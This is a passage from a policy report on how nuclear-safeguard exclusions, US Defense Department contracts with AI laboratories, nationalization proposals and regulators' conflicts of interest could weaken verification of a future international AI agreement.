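Six federal bodies, including the Energy Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, are lead agencies under the protocol, and any of them may invoke the exclusion when its national-security interests are at stake. Other parts of the government can dispute a Defense Department decision through internal procedures. These procedures could stop one military office from excluding much of the nuclear industry for its own convenience, but everyone involved works for the government whose secrets are at issue.

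### Whether the IAEA learns what the United States removed

The IAEA may never learn about a site that the Defense Department removes from a list or declaration before the United States sends it. The department's instruction specifies which American officials must be notified of an exclusion, but it does not require anyone to notify the IAEA. The instruction governs only the Defense Department, so another department could still notify the agency.

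The IAEA would be more likely to notice if the United States removed a facility from a list it had already sent, because the agency could compare the old list with the new one. The NRC publishes its part of the list, so outsiders can make the same comparison for facilities the NRC licenses. But a facility may also be removed because it has closed, and the instruction does not require the Defense Department to give the IAEA a reason.

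If officials invoke the exclusion during a visit, the inspectors will know that they cannot enter a particular place, but they may learn nothing about what is inside. If the department had excluded the Ohio company's research before Commerce submitted the declaration, the IAEA would have no reason to ask for a visit.

The IAEA therefore knows that the United States makes exclusions, and can sometimes identify a facility that has been removed, but the instruction does not entitle it to a full list. It cannot estimate from the American declaration how much nuclear work is missing, because the declaration could be identical whether the government had excluded three projects or three hundred.

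### British withdrawals

In June 2018, Britain signed an agreement with the IAEA accepting safeguards on its civil nuclear material, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2018). Britain must give the IAEA a list of the facilities that hold this material and keep it up to date. It may remove a facility from the list at any time for national-security reasons, and may also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards, but it must give advance notice of either step.

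Under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, Britain does not need the agency's consent to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards, and the agreement's articles on exclusion set no limit on the amount. The agreement had not yet entered into force when the government published it in November 2018, but the withdrawal notices Britain now reports follow the procedure it sets out.

Britain has recently withdrawn very little material under this right. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025* lists 29 notifications. Twenty-six covered 408 kilograms of depleted uranium in shielding containers, one covered five grams of uranium, and two covered less than a milligram of plutonium and uranium. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2024* lists 36 notifications, of which 33 covered 586 kilograms of depleted uranium in containers and the other three covered less than 25 milligrams of material altogether. Britain withdrew no enriched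 uranium in either year.

Some containers are shielded with depleted uranium, a heavy by-product of enrichment that blocks radiation well. Defense establishments borrow these containers while replacing old radioactive sources, so the withdrawals from safeguards are temporary, and the totals may count the same container more than once. Other withdrawals are tiny samples for tasks such as calibrating instruments. Civil organizations supply them because no facility outside safeguards has the material in the required quantities and forms.

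The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, the amount it associates with one bomb, is eight kilograms, or eight million times a milligram. So the UK government has used its very broad right to withdraw material mostly to move shielding, at least in these two years. Publishing a false total would be risky for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), because the IAEA should have received each notice in advance.

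The notices are nevertheless only partial evidence of British restraint. They record material that left safeguards, but not material that Britain made for its weapons and never placed under safeguards. A government that already has enough military plutonium also has little reason to take more from its civil stock. If Britain decided to enlarge its arsenal, the agreement would let it withdraw civil plutonium after giving notice.

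Even so, the British notices give the IAEA information that the American review does not. If Britain withdrew five tonnes of plutonium, the IAEA would know and could tell its governing board. If the United States makes an exclusion before sending a declaration, the IAEA has no earlier figure to compare.

### What the IAEA can conclude

In its annual summary for 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 countries that had both comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol. In another 61 such countries, it could say this only of declared material, because it was still assessing whether any undeclared material existed.

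The IAEA's conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states is much narrower. The agency concludes only that nuclear material under safeguards in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or was "withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". This does not cover excluded facilities or eligible ones that the IAEA did not select. Using the 2018 counts, the conclusion would apply to 11 facilities, or parts of them, and leave out the other 406 on the five states' lists.

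The clause about withdrawals also makes the conclusion compatible with military use. If Britain gave proper notice and took a tonne of plutonium from a selected facility to make warheads, the IAEA could still truthfully issue the same conclusion. The inspectors would have checked everything the agreement required.

In its report on 2018, the IAEA stated that France, Russia, Britain and the United States had made no withdrawals from their selected facilities that year. China was the only one of the five states it did not name, which implies that China had withdrawn something. The material may not have gone into weapons, and might have been as harmless as the samples Britain withdraws. Even so, a conclusion about all five states needs to allow for withdrawals.

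A reader who saw only the words "remained in peaceful activities" could easily mistake the IAEA's conclusion about the United States for the one it draws about Japan. The IAEA also assesses whether Japan has undeclared nuclear material, whereas the IAEA and the United States both accept that the United States has such material.

### What voluntary offers can and cannot do

The offers seem to have achieved part of their original purpose. Germany, Japan and many other countries accepted inspections that the nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept. Something similar happened with the Additional Protocol. During its negotiation in the 1990s, many countries without nuclear weapons urged the United States to accept the same terms. By the end of March 2002, 61 countries had signed their own protocols, and Powell credited the American signature with influencing many of the early decisions to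 sign.

Powell was asking the Senate to approve the protocol, so he had a reason to emphasize its diplomatic benefits. Other countries also had their own reasons to sign. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors learned how far Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program had advanced, and governments wanted an IAEA that could find the next one. The American offer probably helped, but it is hard to say how many countries would have refused without it.

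The promise of equal commercial treatment has been kept less well. In 2018 the IAEA made about 1.4 inspections for each facility or smaller location in the 67 countries where it applied its most developed form of safeguards. In the United States, it made four inspections for 292 eligible facilities, or one for every 73. A German fuel company could reasonably complain that its American competitor was hardly ever inspected, though the American government could reply that it had opened the facilities and the IAEA had chosen not to inspect them.

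The IAEA has also gained practice. Powell wrote that American information and access would help it develop better ways to find undeclared nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. Inspectors can test a camera or an accounting method at a large enrichment plant whose owner isn't trying to deceive them, then use it where operators may be less cooperative. The concentration of inspections at enrichment plants is consistent with this purpose, but also with a decision to watch the most sensitive facilities.

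None of these benefits requires the IAEA to know how large the five states' weapons programs are. Powell told the president that the protocol contained no disarmament undertakings. The exclusion does little damage to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's main inspection system, because that system exists to check other countries' promises. An AI agreement meant to limit the leading powers' own military programs could not copy the exclusion without exempting much of what it was supposed to limit.

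The American projects to dilute highly enriched uranium come closest to an exception. Dilution turns the uranium into reactor fuel, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, so inspectors at those sites could confirm that a known quantity had lost its immediate military value. But they could not tell how much highly enriched uranium the United States still had elsewhere, or whether it was making more. To verify a limit on weapons material, they would have to measure the remaining stock, including the part the United States had excluded from safeguards.

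## Defense contracts and proposals to nationalize AI laboratories

By mid-2026 the US Defense Department had signed agreements with most of the leading American AI companies. An AI exclusion that covered defense-funded research, as the nuclear exclusion does, could therefore apply to much of the industry.

The ways a government can tie itself to a laboratory, from weakest to strongest, are buying a commercial model, ordering a custom or classified version, paying for research, compelling the company to produce something, owning shares in it, and owning it outright. A stronger tie makes it easier to argue that the laboratory's work belongs to national defense, but a loosely worded defense exclusion might cover even a laboratory with a weak tie.

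### Buying models and paying for new ones

A laboratory changes the least when the government simply buys its commercial model. If an army base uses the same chatbot as a law firm, the company has no new data center or training run to hide. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), has given military commands access to general-purpose models under what it calls a "commercial-first" policy.

A model customized for government use creates a stronger tie between the laboratory and the government, but it is not necessarily a better product. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials now use government-tuned frontier models on GenAI.mil, an unclassified military platform. One official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems.

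Classified versions matter more to an inspectorate, because they run where inspectors could not normally go. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". It lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first announcement did not include Oracle, and the Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about the financial terms, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026).

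The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies permit broad uses. Google's reportedly covers "any lawful government purpose", according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. OpenAI has ruled out domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions, but The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that legal experts doubt such promises mean much without explicit contract terms.

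The department also pays laboratories to develop new tools. In July 2025 the CDAO announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The four companies would receive the full $800 million only if the department exercised all its options. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the awards as two-year contracts, which makes the maximum about $100 million a year for each company.

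More than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers became public after The Intercept, an American news site, sued for them. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that AI companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The military also wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A model trained to refuse less often would be an adapted model, which a state might or might not have to declare.

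These prototypes became the basis of tools that the department now runs on classified networks. Ordinary research under a contract can therefore become a secret military system, even if the laboratory keeps the same owner and builds nothing that an outsider would notice. The papers are heavily redacted, so they show the purpose of the work more clearly than its technical content.

### Compelled production and the dispute with Anthropic

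A government can also try to force a laboratory to supply its technology. The United States came close to doing this in early 2026, during a dispute over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. These dates come from a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated people's rights. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not constrain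 military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later he declared the company a supply-chain risk instead. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, federal judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these steps were contradictory, because the first would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the second treated it as a threat.

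The designation pushed Anthropic out of military work, whereas compulsion would have involved it more deeply. Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies' models. He admitted that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without a dispute.

Anthropic sued over two designations made under different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the first was "illegal and baseless" and that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Anthropic won on four of its five claims. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

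The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the appeals case covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court did not require evidence of malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. Every laboratory trains its own models, so this reasoning could give the department considerable power over the others, although the court also relied on Anthropic's conduct.

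Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

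The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about international inspection. But a laboratory might one day want a contract term allowing it to tell an inspectorate about its military work. After this case, its lawyers would probably warn that the Pentagon could respond by cutting the company off. A company can still refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic did, and Anthropic's victory in California shows that courts will sometimes protect a company that does. Still, keeping quiet and letting its government decide what to declare would be safer for the company.

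### Government shareholdings

Owning shares could give a government influence that lasts longer than a contract. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder. President Trump was considering a similar stake in Nvidia by the end of November 2026, though he had not raised it with the company, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need the help.

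In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading AI companies. The government would hold voting shares and receive equal representation on each company's board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Sanders wanted the public to share the profits and help decide how the technology develops.

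Trump, who rarely agrees with Sanders, said such a plan could almost become "a partnership with the American public". Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* relays a report that officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about the companies voluntarily giving up shares. *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) says that in July OpenAI was considering giving the government 5 percent, without the board seats Sanders wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

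These two plans would have different effects on verification. A 5 percent stake without board seats would give the government money but little new information. Half the seats on a board would let government directors ask about every large data center and training run. If the government then left a data center or training run out of its declaration, it would struggle to claim that the company had deceived it.

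Even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to protect a company that it may also be responsible for regulating. Dolan calculates that the US government's $10 billion investment in Intel had grown to $50 billion by June 2026. A scandal about undeclared computing at a laboratory could wipe out a gain of that size. However, none of these proposals would automatically place a laboratory's work under a security exclusion, because a government can own shares in a company that does nothing secret.

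### Proposals for a government project

The best-known proposal for a government AI project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. This was the first of its 32 recommendations and assigned a role to the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk.

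Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. On this account, the project could resemble the July 2025 awards with a much larger budget, and ownership of the companies would not change. The name suggests a state takeover of the laboratories, since the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs at secret government sites. But the wartime project also relied on contractors, such as DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

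In a June 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted, but did not propose, some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave such a powerful technology to startups. He thought the laboratories' relationship with the Pentagon might look like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. The contracts since then fit part of this forecast, but the government mainly buys models and does not yet run such a project. The companies still choose most of their own research and sell most of it to the public.

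Some writers use "soft nationalization" to mean a gradual increase in government control that leaves companies in private hands. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that this has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, export controls, dependence on government purchases and national-security vetoes. He thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies. His definition captures real changes, but it is so broad that a subsidized solar panel factory might count as partly nationalized. A more useful question for an inspectorate is whether a government can keep a particular laboratory's work secret, and an export control does not give it that power.

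Others want full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few rich owners cannot be trusted with it. His concern is private power rather than the Commission's fear of China, but either approach could lead to laboratories owned or directed by a state that treats their work as a matter of national survival.

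### The case against government control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the free-market R Street Institute, Adam Thierer notes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control, always on the grounds that the technology was too powerful to leave alone. This history is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims about AI. But people also called for governments to control nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone now thinks private companies should own them. Thierer's argument is strongest if AI is more like earlier information technology than like nuclear weapons.

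Dolan warns that state ownership may drive away private investors, politicize decisions about AI and leave taxpayers with the losses. Intel's shares rose fivefold in the months after the government bought in, so investors can evidently tolerate a state shareholder. However, Intel is a single company whose shares rose during a boom, and a half stake would be much larger than the tenth the government took in Intel.

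The Commission's proposal could also damage any future agreement. If the United States announced a national project to reach AGI first, China would have more reason to believe it was in a race, and therefore to hide its own program. Supporters could answer that China is already racing and that American restraint would only give it the lead. They disagree with critics mainly about whether this race exists, and the critics complained that the Commission had offered little evidence of it.

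Nationalizing an AI laboratory could make verification easier in one way and harder in another. A government can claim that a private company hid a training run from it, but it would not have that excuse for a laboratory it directs. However, the laboratory's staff would probably need security clearances and it might have few outside customers, so fewer people would be free to contradict a false declaration. The second effect seems more important if the government intends to deceive, because the lack of an excuse matters little until somebody has found the site.

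### State ties in China

The Chinese state can require help from an AI company without a contract or an ownership stake. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges all organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to protect any secrets they learn about it. A Chinese engineer who knew that an intelligence agency was using a model would therefore have a legal duty not to tell an inspector.

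The Chinese state also holds small stakes that carry unusual rights. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies acquired 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops AI models and owns TikTok, and the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A stake this small earns almost no money, so the state presumably wanted the board seat. Kalash describes China's pursuit of AI infrastructure as both an industrial and a geopolitical project.

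None of this proves that a particular Chinese laboratory is doing secret military work. Companies have commercial reasons to develop AI, and a broad legal duty is not evidence of how often officials use it. But an exclusion based on defense funding would suit China's system poorly. If an agency could obtain a model by order, without defense funding, China might have to declare work that the United States could exclude. Chinese negotiators would therefore have a reason to ask for wider wording, such as "activities related to national security".

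### What one contract could remove from verification

If an AI agreement copied the nuclear exclusion's treatment of funded research and exempted "defense-funded programs", the effect would depend on what counted as a program. The laboratory in the following example is hypothetical, but its contract is the same size as those of July 2025.

The laboratory has 100,000 AI chips and annual revenue of $20 billion. It used 60,000 of the chips to train its main commercial model and has reserved the same 60,000 for the next one. The Defense Department pays it $200 million over two years to adapt the commercial model for military planning. Forty engineers do this work on another 500 chips in a locked hall. The contract brings in $100 million a year, or 0.5 percent of the laboratory's revenue.

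The program can mean only the work that the defense money pays for, or it can also include whatever that work depends on.

| At the laboratory | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 chips in the locked hall | Excluded | Excluded |
| The adapted military model | Excluded | Excluded |
| Interviews with the 40 engineers | Excluded for questions about the contract | Excluded entirely |
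| The commercial model | Declared | Excluded |
| The 60,000 chips used for training | Declared | Excluded |
| The other 39,500 chips | Declared | Declared |

For the same contract and the same sum of money, the narrow reading removes 0.5 percent of the chips from verification and the wide reading removes 60.5 percent.

A government could reasonably defend the wide reading on the grounds that the military version inherits most of its abilities from the commercial one, so an inspector who studied the commercial model and its training could learn a lot about what the military version can do. This argument is weaker for the commercial model the laboratory already sells to the public, because foreign governments can already test it. It is stronger for the next model, which nobody outside the laboratory has seen, but an agreement limiting large training runs would most need to cover that model.

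Even under the narrow reading, inspectors could not verify a ban on a particular military use, although they could still enforce a limit on large training runs at this laboratory. The 500 chips can do 360,000 chip-hours of work in a 30-day month, which would be far too little to train a new frontier model but could be plenty to adapt an existing one.

The word "funded" is also ambiguous. If the Pentagon buys ordinary chatbot subscriptions, it is paying the company, but few people would call the chatbot a defense-funded program. The agreements of May 2026 are harder to classify because their financial terms are unknown. If a fee for running a model on a classified network counted as funding, the wide reading could cover the commercial models and data centers of several of the largest American technology companies. The government could also contribute $1 million to a $1 billion training run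 and claim that defense money had funded it.

A laboratory's owners might welcome that claim, since they would avoid inspections and protect their commercial secrets. Under the wide reading, a company that refused all military work would have to open its whole operation to inspectors, while a competitor with one modest contract could keep them out of most of its own. Companies with no interest in defense would then have a reason to seek a Pentagon contract.

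## Governments that both regulate and sponsor AI laboratories

A government that pays a laboratory for military models may also have to tell an inspectorate what the laboratory is doing. It then has a conflict of interest, because it has a duty to report problems and a reason to keep them quiet. Even honest officials who believe in the AI exports they promote can have such a reason, because bad news about a model makes their job harder.

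When a laboratory trains a model above an agreed limit, the national authority might leave the training run out of its declaration for any of three reasons. The industry may have captured the authority, meaning that the authority's staff have come to see things the company's way, perhaps because they rely on its expertise or hope to work there. A minister may have ordered officials to drop the matter when they would have preferred to report it. Or the authority may have a conflict of interest because its own department has staked its reputation on the laboratory, which can lead it to omit the run without any lobbying or orders.

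These problems need different remedies. Limits on taking industry jobs may prevent capture, but they don't help when a department is judged by its exports. Moving the authority to another department removes that conflict, but the head of government can still give it orders. A conflict is also harder to prove than an order or a bribe, because it may leave no written record. Investigators found good evidence of such a conflict in two cases from the history of nuclear power.

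### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC also built and tested the country's nuclear weapons.

In the mid-1960s, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) study of what a severe reactor accident could do. Reactors had grown, and the researchers found that the damage could be much worse than the AEC had told the public in 1957. The AEC did not publish the update, and it released its papers on the subject only in 1973, under the threat of a lawsuit. It could have published the update with the fair caveat that the study ignored how unlikely such an accident was.

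The AEC faced a similar conflict in its weapons work. It had to protect people living near the Nevada test site from fallout, but it also needed the tests to continue. In 1980 a House subcommittee concluded that the government had disregarded and suppressed evidence of harm to people and sheep.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety, while promotion and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC could reject a reactor without damaging a program of its own, but it had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of their habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy survived at the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

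Congress did not make the same separation on the military side. The Energy Department kept making weapons and overseeing safety at its own plants. In 1988, Congress created an independent safety board for the weapons plants, but the board could only make recommendations. In 1989, FBI agents raided one of the plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that had run it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. An AI agreement would need stricter independent oversight of military programs than of civilian ones, since governments have the most reason to hide their military programs.

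### Japan's nuclear regulator

From 2001, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and this affected how the agency acted. In 2011, a power company disclosed that the agency had asked it to arrange for local people to ask favorable questions at a 2007 public meeting about using plutonium fuel.

The ministry's regulators had also given a whistleblower's name to the company he reported, according to a 2011 article in The New York Times. Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, reported in 2000 that its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had hidden cracks. The public did not learn of the falsified records until 2002.

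An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament to investigate the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant and that TEPCO had not prepared for one. The regulator had still given TEPCO no specific instructions. The commission blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator's place in the ministry cannot explain everything, because the commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise, and TEPCO's engineers might have outargued them in any ministry.

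In 2012 Japan created a new nuclear regulator under the Environment Ministry, led by five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the regulator refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, its first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. But most of the regulator's original staff came from the agency it replaced, and in 2022 it emerged that its officials had privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with the industry ministry.

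Both countries separated their regulators after public controversy, and Japan rewrote its safety rules at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the separation itself achieved. The evidence suggests that separation makes it easier for a regulator to refuse a company, but that it does not give the regulator expertise or stop its officials from consulting former colleagues.

### One department with several jobs

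The US Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2025 President Trump also ordered the department to promote exports of American AI, including chips and models. The government acquired its shares in Intel through an agreement between the company and the department. In October 2026 the department announced plans to give four companies up to $389 million for research on energy semiconductors, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026). None of the four is an AI laboratory, but the amount shows how much larger the department's role as a sponsor is than its role as a tester, for which CAISSI receives $10 million a year.

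CAISI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also promotes AI. NIST (2026) announced in August that it was joining the Genesis Mission, a national program to accelerate AI innovation.

The US Commerce Department already deals with companies over nuclear and chemical declarations, so it would be an obvious choice to collect AI declarations. But if its testers learned of an undeclared training run, they would be reporting on a company whose products their colleagues were helping to sell abroad.

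The US government is also a customer of AI companies. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing national-security agencies to adopt AI faster and adapt the best commercial systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that the memorandum calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. Guarding them is a sensible precaution against spying, but an official could easily cite the same instruction to keep out international inspectors, since some would be foreign nationals.

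### Why the testing center went quiet

CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics quoted in the story fear that the government is politicizing the center's decisions, and that the center may alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, which would be a form of capture. The Commerce Department's export work adds a possible conflict of interest.

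The timing complicates the first explanation. Congress was already asking in August why the reports had stopped, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* first reported a plan to transfer three senior officials on 12 October, so the transfer cannot have caused the reports to stop. However, the article also states that about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center, so White House influence may have begun before the reports stopped.

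The center might publish little even if everyone wanted it to publish more, because it has lost its leaders and some of its staff. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money, which would be surprising if the company had already captured it, although a company might also prefer a friendly tester to a strict regulator.

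The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right. An inspectorate would have the same difficulty working out why a national authority had stopped disclosing test results. Whatever the reason, other governments lose results they could have used.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on checking AI models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks: internal company controls, an internal team that tests them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method.

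The auditors report to the board committee, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If an auditor discovered that a laboratory had trained a model in a data center that its government never declared, the auditor would tell the directors, who might already know. Nothing in the quoted text requires anyone to tell the government or an inspectorate, and the company could hire a different auditor the following year.

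The accord could still help inspectors, because it calls for companies to monitor their models during training as well as after release, which should produce records that inspectors could later request. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Such a law could require the auditors to report outside the company.

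At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. These deadlines make the accord more concrete, but the checks concern whether a company's models behave as intended, so a secret military model could pass all of them.

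### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the group. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

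The Force has to both keep the United States ahead in AI and look for problems. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* relays a Wall Street Journal account of its charter, which calls for a review of AI risks and of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report, or until around the beginning of February 2027. A frank report might describe incidents at the laboratories that the United States depends on to stay ahead.

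Two of the leaders have conflicts of interest from their other jobs. Michael oversaw the transfer of the Pentagon's classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies, so he would be judging the safety of models that his department uses. Clayton heads the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which reportedly wants to use a commercial model to break into foreign networks.

Clayton argues that being first in AI will help the United States deal with the risks, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), so he sees no conflict between leadership and safety. As a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies disclose to investors, he has experience making reluctant firms report bad news. But reporting American activities to an international inspectorate could reduce the country's lead, and his argument gives him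 no reason to accept that.

A better argument for having an intelligence chief prepare the declaration is that he can find out about classified programs. A small office in the Commerce Department might never hear of a secret training run at the Pentagon. The officials who know enough to write a complete declaration are therefore likely to have the most reason to leave something out.

The Justice Department has a similar mix of duties. Its new task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, but it also advises on legislation to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, before seeking charges in AI cases. The purpose may simply be to prevent duplicated work, but the notice also gives officials whose duties include promoting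 innovation early warning of a case against a laboratory.

### A British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in much the same position as its American counterpart. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also seeks AI investment and signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. AISI has nevertheless continued to publish, including about an accident of its own.

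AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, so money may explain part of the difference. Britain also has less to lose, because publishing worrying findings about an American model does not embarrass a leading British company or reveal a British military program. AISI's openness shows that officials in a department that promotes AI can report bad news, but AISI has not had to publish anything that British intelligence wanted to keep secret.

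### Domestic remedies

Moving the national authority to a separate ministry would address the conflict of interest most directly, because an environment or justice ministry has no AI exports to defend. But the nuclear cases suggest that governments also need to limit how officials move between the old ministry and the new authority. The new ministry would also need staff with security clearances and a legal right to question the armed forces.

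Fixed terms are meant to protect an authority's leaders from dismissal. A term of several years might have helped the CAISSI director who was fired within days, though it could not have kept his successor from resigning. Fixed terms also protect leaders only if courts enforce them. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. That year the Supreme Court also let Trump remove members of other independent bodies while their lawsuits continued.

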